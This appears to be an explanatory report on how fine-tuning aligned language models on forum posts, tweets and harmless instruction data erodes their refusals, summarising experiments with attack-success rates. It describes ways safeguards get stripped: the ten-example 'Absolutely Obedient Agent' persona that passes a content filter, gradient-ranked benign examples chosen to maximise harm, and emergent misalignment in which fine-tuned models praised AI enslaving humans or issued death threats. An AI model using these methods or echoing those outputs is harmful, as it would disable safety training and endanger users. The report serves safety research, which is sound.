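# Erosion of safety training when aligned language models are fine-tuned on uncurated community text

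## What safety training does and why people fine-tune on community text

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and draws one from those probabilities. Developers train the model in stages. In the first, pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts text well across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which will continue a racist rant as readily as a recipe because the web contains both.

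After pretraining, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful content, using example conversations and often people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A model that has had this safety training is called an aligned model. According to Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, pretraining gives the model both its general knowledge and its internal representations of harmful content, and the later training connects those representations to a refusal. On their account, safety training changes how the model responds when someone asks how to make a poison, but doesn't remove what it learned about making one.

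Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. The dataset usually consists of pairs, a prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ that the model should learn to give, and the training minimises

$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability the model gives the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Minimizing this quantity makes the training answers as probable as possible. The logarithm turns the probability of a whole answer into a sum over its tokens, so every token affects the weights, including the misspellings and the swearing. The formula has no term for refusals, so if the dataset contains none, training does not reward the model for continuing to refuse.

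Many people fine-tune with LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that such methods typically train less than 1% of a model's parameters.

To find out whether a model still refuses, researchers send it a list of harmful requests and calculate its attack success rate. Guo and colleagues define it as

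$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\big]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harmful requests and the judge is usually another language model that reads each answer. A model that answers 30 of 300 such requests harmfully has a rate of 10%. An aligned model should start near zero, and the rate can climb steeply even after fine-tuning on harmless data.

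### Why people train on community text

Most people who train on forum posts, chats or social media want the model to stop sounding like an assistant. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other chat models on human tweets to get a casual social-media style for *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of human-like machine-written posts. Hobbyists do it for company or amusement. A model card on the hosting service FriendliAI describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that its maker trained on 10,000 conversations from the chat platform Discord to give it the persona of a "random guy" who types in lower case. The model is intended for Discord bots and roleplay. In *Fine-tuning an abomination based on myself* (2025), the blogger taskylizard describes training a model on years of personal Discord messages as an afternoon project.

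People can do this kind of fine-tuning on consumer hardware. According to Featherless' *Discord Micae Hermes 3 3B* page, the maker of another Discord chat model trained it for 17 days on a GTX 1080, a gaming graphics card from 2016. The page also lists the model as not safety-aligned for use without moderation.

Social scientists fine-tune on community text for a different reason. They want simulated people whose opinions and manners resemble those of a real group, and the standard assistant voice makes this harder. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) fine-tuned on social media posts to correct a style it calls "sometimes robotic, or overagreeable". *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on users' posting histories so that the models would reply as those users do. The largest collection of this kind in this report is from *RedditPersona*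 (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 16 million comments from 112 Reddit forums about city life.

Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, wanted to learn what online diet and body-image communities believe without surveying their members. They collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users, linked users who retweeted one another, and found six communities, including one that promotes eating disorders and one that opposes diet culture. They kept up to 10,000 of the most fluent tweets from each community and paired every tweet with a stock instruction such as "What would you tweet?" They added 52,000 general-purpose examples from the public Alpaca dataset so that the model could still follow other instructions, then trained one copy of Meta's Llama-3 per community.

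The fine-tuned models imitated their communities' tweets well. An annotator who knew these communities compared the models' tweets with those of a model that had not been fine-tuned but had seen sample tweets in its prompt, and preferred the fine-tuned model's tweet in 248 of 300 cases. Chu and colleagues then gave each fine-tuned model a clinical screening questionnaire for eating disorders, sampling 50 answers to each question. The pro-eating-disorder model scored 45.0 on concern about weight and shape, and the anti-eating-disorder model scored 13.3.

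Their study did not test whether the models declined requests they ought to refuse, or how they behaved on topics other than dieting. Chu and colleagues did measure toxicity and harm, but only to see how closely the model matched the community, so if the community glorified starvation, a model that glorified it to the same degree counted as a success. Ghaffari and colleagues likewise scored their models on fluency and resemblance to real Reddit text, and did not test refusals. Work of this kind establishes that a model can take on a group's voice and some of its beliefs, but evidence on whether the model's other safeguards survive has to come from other studies.

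### How community text differs from curated data

A curated fine-tuning set such as Alpaca pairs a clear instruction with a complete and courteous answer. Community text has no such pairs, so people who train on it either create them or use continual pretraining, in which the model keeps predicting raw text. To create the pairs, Chu and colleagues wrote stock instructions themselves. *When Detection Fails* used GPT-4o to extract a topic from each tweet, then made the prompt a request for a tweet on that topic. Ghaffari and colleagues put a Reddit post and some of its comments in the user's turn and used the next commenter's reply as the assistant's answer.

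Relabelling community replies as assistant responses can train a model on text that doesn't suit an assistant. In one dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, someone asks which songs listeners most often misunderstand. The reply, now labelled "assistant", says that the writer's mom loves Hozier's "Take Me to Church" but doesn't understand it at all. This is a good Reddit comment, but it teaches an assistant to talk as if it had a mother. Other replies make sense only to someone who has seen the linked page or knows the running joke.

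The tone differs too. Forum members insult each other, use slang and post things they do not mean; taskylizard describes the messages in that project as mostly "shitposts" with terrible formatting. Forum members may ignore, mock or answer a dangerous question, but they almost never refuse as an assistant does, by explaining that they are unable to help.

Most community text is off-policy data, meaning text the model would have been unlikely to write itself. Ghaffari and colleagues measured how unlikely with perplexity, a score that rises as a model finds a text harder to predict. Before fine-tuning, IBM's Granite 4.1-3B scored 58 on held-out Reddit replies; versions fine-tuned on community text scored between 38 and 49. To lower the score, fine-tuning had to move the weights towards a way of writing that earlier training had steered the model away from.

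### Style, refusals and character

Fine-tuning on community text can change a model in three ways, and a casual user may confuse them. The first is the intended change in style, such as when the model swears like a forum user but still tells a worried parent to call poison control. The second is weakened refusals, where the model complies with harmful requests it used to decline, such as a request for help poisoning someone. The third is broad misalignment, which researchers call "emergent misalignment", where the model behaves harmfully without any harmful request. For example, a user mentions being bored, and the model suggests taking old pills from the medicine cabinet.

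The experiment that made broad misalignment famous used programming data rather than forum text. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the data was code with a security hole that the user was not told about. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. After a similar check removed incoherent answers, a judge model scored the rest for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave none.

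Betley and colleagues compared this model with several others. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the data had asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes, which led the researchers to suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. Most relevant here, they found that a model's refusals and its broader behavior can change separately. Models they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, even though they gave malicious answers unprompted in ordinary conversation.

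Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, reached a compatible result with a broader test. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause broad misalignment, and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and abuse, separately from the refusal rate. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate, Google's Gemma-3-12B worsened by 0.22 on average, while its refusal rate rose by 2.5 percentage points. Averages over thirteen datasets can hide large differences between them, but these provide no evidence that a general collapse of refusals caused the misbehaviour.

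It is unclear how robust the insecure-code result is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that the original team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Domingues and colleagues, whose largest model has 70 billion parameters, recorded a rate of 0.00 for insecure code on the original eight questions, but they found a shift towards discriminatory answers in more detailed tests.

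The Discord models above have 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the insecure-code figures provide little direct evidence about them. But Betley and colleagues cite later work in which bad medical advice and similar datasets misaligned models with as few as half a billion parameters. Most of that work used text written at least partly by other models, and Betley and colleagues list human-written data as an open question. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to persona features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to kinds of character. This proposed mechanism would be relevant to any text with a strong character.

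### Refusal rate and harmful content

When studying weakened refusals, researchers measure both whether the model declined and whether what it wrote could do harm. The two results can differ, because a model may open with a warning and then give the instructions anyway, or it may agree to help and produce something useless.

Measures of refusal and harmfulness disagree often enough to matter. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a refusal check and Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content, disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests, or 10.6%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that measures of compliance and harmfulness did not agree on the same fine-tuned models. A model with a high refusal rate can still give more toxic answers when it does not refuse. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers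 fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly, a harmless set of instructions and answers, and looked only at the harmful requests that the model did not refuse. Some of its answers were more toxic than before fine-tuning, and one threatened to kill the user for voting.

One remedy is to score both at once. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) does so with an actionable-content rate,

$$A_t = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_i = 0 \,\wedge\, s_i \ge t\}$$

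in which $f_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ refuses and 0 if it does not, $s_i$ rates how specific and usable its harmful detail is, and $t$ is the threshold for counting it. The rate is the percentage of all $N$ answers that both engage with the request and supply detail someone could act on. A single judge model supplies both scores, so its mistakes about one can carry over to the other.

Community text makes both refusal detection and content judging harder to trust. Some studies, including *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026), detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. Such a search could miss a refusal written in forum slang and count it as compliance. Content judges can also misjudge incoherent answers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it began to answer harmful requests with single letters,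 and Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe.

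## Experiments with harmless data: how much refusals weaken

If a model fine-tuned on forum text helps with a poisoning, it may have learned to do so from the forum, or further training alone may have removed its refusals. Experiments with harmless data measure how much further training weakens refusals when nothing in the text is objectionable.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, October 2023) fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, on the Alpaca dataset and on Dolly, a dataset with roughly 15,000 human-written answers. To test the models, they assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only answers that scored 5 counted towards the attack success rate. Later studies call this test HEx-PHI.

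One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass through Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama 2's rate started close to zero and reached 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. For comparison, five passes through 100 openly harmful examples raised the rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the harmless data with the officially recommended settings, so a developer could get this result without doing anything reckless. After every harmless dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, so a test with few such requests would have shown a smaller effect.

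Qi and colleagues also gave the model a new identity by writing ten training conversations in which it calls itself AOA, an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and cheerfully carries out innocent requests such as writing something funny about cats. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. After training on these ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to up to 87.3% of the harmful requests and Llama 2 to up to 72.1%, when the tester addressed the model as AOA. With the same wording but no training, both rates were 0%. Forum personas rarely promise obedience, so these figures are little direct evidence of how a Discord bot would behave. But they show that data which passes a content filter can weaken refusals nearly as much as openly harmful data.

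### Which harmless examples do most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for a way to tell in advance which harmless examples would weaken refusals. Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ takes one training step on a harmless example $z$, which moves the weights to $\theta'$. Its loss $\ell$ on some other text $z'$ (a number that falls as the model finds the text more probable) then drops by roughly

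$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and each gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ measures how the loss changes with small changes in each weight. The product is large when training on either text would move the weights in similar directions. If $z'$ is a harmful answer, a large product means that training on $z$ makes that answer more likely, even if $z$ looks harmless.

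Luxi He and colleagues scored each harmless example by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient for ten harmful answers, minus how closely it matched safe answers to the same ten requests. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually shows whether it will refuse.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the model answered 13.0% of the requests harmfully. The rate was 66.5% after training on the 100 top-ranked examples, and 71.0% with a simpler ranking by similarity of the model's internal state. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, and training on the 100 bottom-ranked examples gave 3.8%.

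Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or arithmetic. He et al. tested both types by training on 100 randomly chosen list examples, which gave a rate of 39.4%, and on 100 mathematical ones, which gave 56.3%. They then took random examples of the kind that had produced 13.0% and rewrote the answers as lists. The rate rose to 55.5%, although the questions were the same and the answers differed mostly in layout. They suggest that such data teaches the model to start its answers with "1." where it used to start with "I'm sorry".

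Forum replies are rarely numbered lists, so they may lack this trigger. But they also rarely open with an apology, as refusals often do. If layout alone can quadruple the damage, an experiment on community text needs to separate the effect of the replies' format from the effect of their content.

### A hundred unselected examples

Guo and colleagues found that the damage could be severe even when the training examples were chosen at random. They tested three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the released model, one trained further on 256 refusals, and one trained further on about 10,000. Both of the further-trained versions scored 0% on HEx-PHI at the start. Guo and colleagues then trained all the weights of each version on 100 random Alpaca examples for five passes.

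| Starting version | Llama 3.1 before | Llama 3.1 after | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| About 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

Dolly gave similar results, between 64.5% and 79.6%. A Llama model trained to refuse by a different method, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, went from 0% to 67.0%.

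Guo and colleagues also picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, to see whether careful selection would protect the model. They describe the damage from selected and random examples as comparable, but their figures slightly favour selection. With He and colleagues' ranking, the low-conflict examples took the released Llama to 52.7%, and a second ranking method gave 66.7%, against 76.2% for random examples. Selection usually reduced the damage, though it increased it in one of the six comparisons, and every version still ended above 52%.

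Knowledge weakened less than refusals did. After fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples, a Llama model previously trained on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% on a set of such questions, and the equivalent Qwen model fell from 96.1% to 91.4%. Guo and colleagues summarise the loss as about 10%, and attribute the difference between knowledge and refusals to how the final layers turn a recognised harmful request into a refusal.

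However, this training also damaged Llama in other ways. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the released Llama dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, and guessing among the four options would score 25%. Qwen's results are easier to interpret, because it lost fewer than five points on MMLU after 100 examples while its attack success rate rose by 56 points.

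### Repeated runs and toxic answers

All these percentages have a margin of error, which most studies do not estimate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* estimates it by repeating each training run five times with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The researchers trained small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly and tested them with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. Compliance rose in every case. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through Dolly complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. He and colleagues found similar variation, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points on their 13.0% for random Alpaca examples.

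The researchers describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose names lack the "Instruct" that the companies use for their aligned releases. If the links are right, these models had little safety training to lose, and some of the rise in compliance came from learning to follow instructions at all. The size of the rise is a poor estimate of how much safety training an aligned model would lose, though the spread between seeds is still informative.

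Fine-tuning on Dolly made Mistral's answers more toxic, as it had with some of GPT-4o-mini's. When Mistral complied with a hate-speech request, its answers scored higher on average on Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and the worst ones scored much higher. Asked for a death threat, the Dolly-trained Mistral wrote a long one that scored 0.91 out of 1. The Llama model's average score barely changed, but its answers were erratic. Given the same request to insult Asian students, it rebuked the user in one sample and called the students enemies of the nation in another. So when a model trained on forum text produces abuse on request, the abuse did not necessarily come from that training data.

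In the same study, the researchers had the small Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. Compliance with harmful requests rose far less than it did with the datasets' answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it fell slightly. The questions and procedure were the same, so the difference came from how unfamiliar the answers were to the model. Community text is mostly off-policy, so this evidence suggests it is riskier than text in the model's own style. However, this is one experiment on one very small model, and the doubt about its starting point still applies.

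### Studies that found little damage

In several experiments, aligned models kept nearly all their refusals after training on harmless data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples as a control, training three models on them with LoRA. A judge model scored answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The average scores on AdvBench were 1.04 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.13 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.00 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After a longer run, the 3-billion-parameter Llama failed to refuse 4% of requests. The rate was 3% after training on 1,000 grade-school maths problems and 2% after training on 1,000 conversation summaries.

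One hundred Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' method had severely weakened Llama 2's refusals, but they had little effect on the three models. The models' AdvBench scores averaged between 1.04 and 1.59 after fine-tuning, whereas Llama 2 had reached about 4 on a similar scale. Wang and colleagues call the damage from earlier harmless datasets comparatively modest in their setting.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with ordinary settings and measured an attack success rate of 16.0%, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They then varied the learning rate, the number of examples processed before each update, and the number of passes through the data. The best combination cut the rate to 4.6%, and the model scored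 slightly higher than before on a test of general instruction-following. With Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%. Training on the ten obedient-agent conversations gave a rate of 45.8% with ordinary settings and 0% with tuned ones.

Their explanation is that refusals survive only while the weights stay close to where safety training left them, and that small, steady updates keep them close. As evidence, they added increasing amounts of random noise to an aligned model's weights, without any further training, and its refusals failed before its general usefulness did. Kim and colleagues also trained on ORCA, another harmless instruction set, without any special precautions. The attack success rate was 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.2% after 50,000. They checked whether ORCA's similarity to a safety dataset explained these low rates, but the similarity was too slight.

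Tuning the training settings helped less in other models. The rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3, so both models still complied with a substantial share. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts try to trick a model into complying, Llama 2 fine-tuned with the adjusted settings still failed 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% under ordinary settings. Kim and colleagues do not report how the models did on these prompts before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of that failure fine-tuning caused.

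Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen3 models with LoRA and tracked their harmful answers over five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes and then declined. By the end, only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was more harmful on average than at the start. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers 5.1% of the time before training, compared with 6.9% after training on maths problems and 3.6% after training on science questions with worked reasoning. The researchers could not explain the later decline. It matters in practice because a developer would keep the version from the last pass, which was usually the most accurate on the intended task.

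### Where the disagreement comes from

Most of these studies used Alpaca, which makes them easier to compare.

| Study | Starting model | Training on Alpaca | Safety test | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Full dataset, all weights | HEx-PHI | 16.1% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 random examples | AdvBench | 13.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Full dataset, tuned settings | AdvBench, refusal phrases | 8.1% |
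| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples, all weights | HEx-PHI | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples, LoRA | HEx-PHI | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, LoRA | HEx-PHI | 44.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1,000 examples, LoRA | AdvBench, refusal phrases | 4% |

The training method makes the largest difference. Using the same model, data and test, Guo and colleagues measured 75.4% after training all the weights but 2.4% with LoRA, below the model's initial 6.2%. Kim and colleagues measured 16.0% without LoRA and 3.7% with it. The two studies that found the least damage, by Wang and colleagues and by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, used LoRA throughout.

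The number of examples matters with LoRA but hardly at all when all the weights are trained. When Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights, 100 examples did slightly more damage than 5,000. With LoRA, the damage grew with the number of examples, from 2.4% to 44.8% in Llama and from 4.5% to 9.1% in Qwen. This helps explain the gap between Llama's 44.8% and Wang and colleagues' 4%. Counting repeats, Wang and colleagues' longest run used about 4,000 examples, compared with 25,000 in Guo and colleagues' run, and it used half the learning rate.

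Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues each found more damage at higher learning rates. But learning rate can't explain why He and colleagues measured 13.0% and Guo and colleagues 75.4%, since both teams trained on 100 random Alpaca examples with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes.

The starting model explains part of that gap. When He and colleagues repeated their experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, random examples gave 25.9%, twice the figure for Llama 2. Kim and colleagues' untuned results on Dolly range from 16.0% for Llama 2 to 63.5% for Qwen2.5. The amount of refusal training seems to matter less than the choice of model. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, Llama was at 59.6% with about 10,000 extra refusals, and it did worse with 256 extra refusals than with none.

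The rest of the gap probably comes from the safety test. He and colleagues counted only answers with the top harm score, and told their judge to mark down vague or repetitive ones. Guo and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, and their results show how much the requests matter. On StrongReject, another set of harmful prompts, the released Llama resisted only 44.8%. Extra refusal training raised this to 90.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples brought it back to 47.0%. The same 100 examples left the model far less safe than Meta's release on HEx-PHI, but on StrongReject they only cancelled the extra training. Similarly, when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on maths, it became safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of unambiguously harmful requests.

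The experiments show fairly clearly that, in the models tested, harmless data can eliminate most refusals when the developer trains all the weights aggressively. A short LoRA run usually leaves refusals close to where they were, but a long one can weaken them badly in some models. Any single figure for the effect applies only to one combination of model, method and test.

### The baseline for community text

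An experiment on forum posts therefore needs a second copy of the same model as a control, trained with the same settings on an equal amount of harmless text. If a researcher trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a crude forum and the model then answered 70% of HEx-PHI harmfully, the forum's content would not necessarily be the cause, because training on 100 Alpaca examples produced a higher rate. If a brief LoRA run on the same forum gave 20%, the content would be a plausible cause, because a similar run on Alpaca gave 2.4%. The comparison also needs several runs of each, since the random seed can produce a gap of nine or ten points. A third copy, trained on the model's own answers to the same prompts, would show how much of the effect comes from unfamiliar wording.

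The choice of models limits this baseline. The openly available ones had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, which suits a comparison with hobbyists' chatbots but provides little evidence about the largest systems. The newest model fine-tuned in any of the seven studies, Qwen3, dates from 2025. Results may also differ for models that people train through a company's service. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests after training on Alpaca or Dolly, and the researchers attribute this to safeguards that OpenAI adds to its fine-tuning service.

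The baseline also covers weakened refusals only, because none of these studies tested for broad misalignment.

These experiments also don't settle whether the gentle settings that protect refusals would be enough to teach a model a community's voice. Kim and colleagues checked that their tuned models still followed instructions well, but Llama 2 could already do that before they trained it. Getting a model to write like a Discord regular requires a much larger change in its behavior, which may mean changing the weights more.

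## Experiments with human-written text from social media and the web

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained aligned models on popular or attention-seeking Twitter/X posts and control copies of the same models on duller posts, then measured how both sets changed.

The experiment started with one million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and sorted them in two separate ways. The engagement arm used length and popularity, regardless of meaning. Junk posts in this arm had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Under 3% of the posts were that popular, and about 1% were that long. In the quality arm, GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam or boasts about an enviable life, and as controls if they were accurate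 or thoughtful. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators on 76% of a sample.

Each of the four sets has 1.22 million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels. Xing and colleagues could not make them larger because the collection had no more long posts without reactions.

Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on each set. They used continual pretraining on the raw posts, updating all the weights over three passes. Because this makes a model worse at following instructions, they then trained every copy on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

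### How much of the damage comes from junk

To measure refusals, Xing and colleagues sent the models harmful requests from AdvBench, had GPT-4o grade each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and rescaled the average to a risk score with a maximum of 100. The score therefore reflects the average harmfulness of the answers, not the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Nearly all the published scores appear to be the average grade multiplied by 20, which would give a model that refused everything a score of 20 instead of 0. The lowest AdvBench score for any of the four models, 23.2, is consistent with this.

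Before training on any tweets, Llama scored 61.4, equivalent to an average grade of about 3.1. That is high for an aligned model, probably because Xing and colleagues had also trained this starting model on the 5,000 Alpaca examples to keep the comparison fair. They do not report a score for the model as Meta released it. If the released model refused nearly every request, it would have scored a little over 20, and the Alpaca training would account for about 40 points, more than training on any of the tweets added.

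The table lists Llama's scores after training on each kind of text. It includes two further controls: posts drawn at random from the same collection, and text from C4, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages.

| Text used before the Alpaca examples | AdvBench risk score | Rise from 61.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | – |
| Engagement arm, control posts | 68.0 | 6.6 |
| C4 web pages | 75.2 | 13.8 |
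| Random posts | 83.1 | 21.7 |
| Quality arm, control posts | 83.8 | 22.4 |
| Quality arm, junk posts | 84.4 | 23.0 |
| Engagement arm, junk posts | 88.8 | 27.4 |

In the engagement arm, junk posts appear to have caused most of the damage. They raised the score by 27.4 points, compared with 6.6 for control posts, so about three quarters of the rise depended on which posts Llama was trained on. The choice of posts made little difference in the quality arm, where thoughtful posts raised the score by 22.4 points and clickbait and conspiracy theories raised it by only 0.6 points more.

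The arms' results differ largely because their controls differ. Long posts that nobody reacted to did unusually little damage to Llama's refusals, less even than ordinary web pages. With C4 web pages as the control, junk from the engagement arm accounts for 13.6 points, or half of the total rise. With random posts as the control, it accounts for 5.7 points. Random posts are the best stand-in for uncurated community text, and they did 7.9 points more damage than web pages. Most of the damage from an unfiltered scrape therefore came from training on any raw text, and a smaller part came from that text being tweets.

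Post length mattered more than popularity. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, short posts gave a score of 89.8 and long ones 61.2, the same as with no tweets. When they selected by popularity alone, the scores were 71.2 and 64.8. They call popularity the better warning sign in their summary, but that refers to reasoning tests, where popular posts did more damage than short ones. The length result is more relevant to someone training on a chat server, where most messages are a few words long.

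Xing and colleagues do not explain why short posts weaken refusals. One possibility is that the model trains on many more post openings, because the same number of tokens contains at least 40,000 short posts but at most about 12,000 long ones. The first few words of an answer usually determine whether the model refuses, as He and colleagues' work on harmless data indicated. Nobody has tested this explanation on tweets.

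Hostility in the posts is a weaker explanation. An automatic classifier gave the engagement arm's junk an average toxicity of 0.052 out of 1, compared with 0.031 for its controls. The gap was wider in the quality arm, at 0.054 and 0.017, yet the junk and control models there had almost the same risk score. None of these sets is very toxic on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of training on posts from a truly abusive forum.

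### Mixtures, other models and a second test

Xing and colleagues also mixed junk and control posts in different proportions. In the engagement arm, Llama scored 68.6 with 20% junk, nearly the same as with pure control posts. With 50% junk it scored 89.0, and adding more made little difference. This looks like a threshold, but the quality arm does not show one. Every mixture in that arm scored between 83.8 and 89.8, and pure junk was among the lowest.

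The other three models varied widely on AdvBench.

| Model | Start | Engagement control | Engagement junk | Quality control | Quality junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

Averaged over the four models, scores were 11.6 points higher after training on engagement junk than after training on its control, and 1.0 point higher for quality junk than for its control. The control posts also raised the score, by about 8 points in each arm. Llama, which had the most striking numbers, is therefore not typical. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored almost the same after engagement junk as after its control, and training on thoughtful posts made it safer than it was at the start. Qwen3 was safer after quality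 junk than after the quality controls.

Each figure appears to come from a single training run, and in experiments with harmless data, changing only the random seed has produced gaps of nine or ten percentage points. The scales differ, but a gap of one or two points here is unlikely to be meaningful. The 20.8-point gap for Llama is harder to dismiss, particularly because the tiny Qwen2.5 has a gap of 16.8 points.

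A second safety test used prompts from HH-RLHF, which includes people's attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers. Llama's score, where higher is worse, was 57.2 before the training, 63.4 after training on the engagement controls and 70.8 after training on the engagement junk. In the quality arm, it scored 61.8 with the controls and 70.2 with the junk, so on this test low-quality posts did more harm than thoughtful ones. The size of the junk effect depends on the test prompts as well as on the controls.

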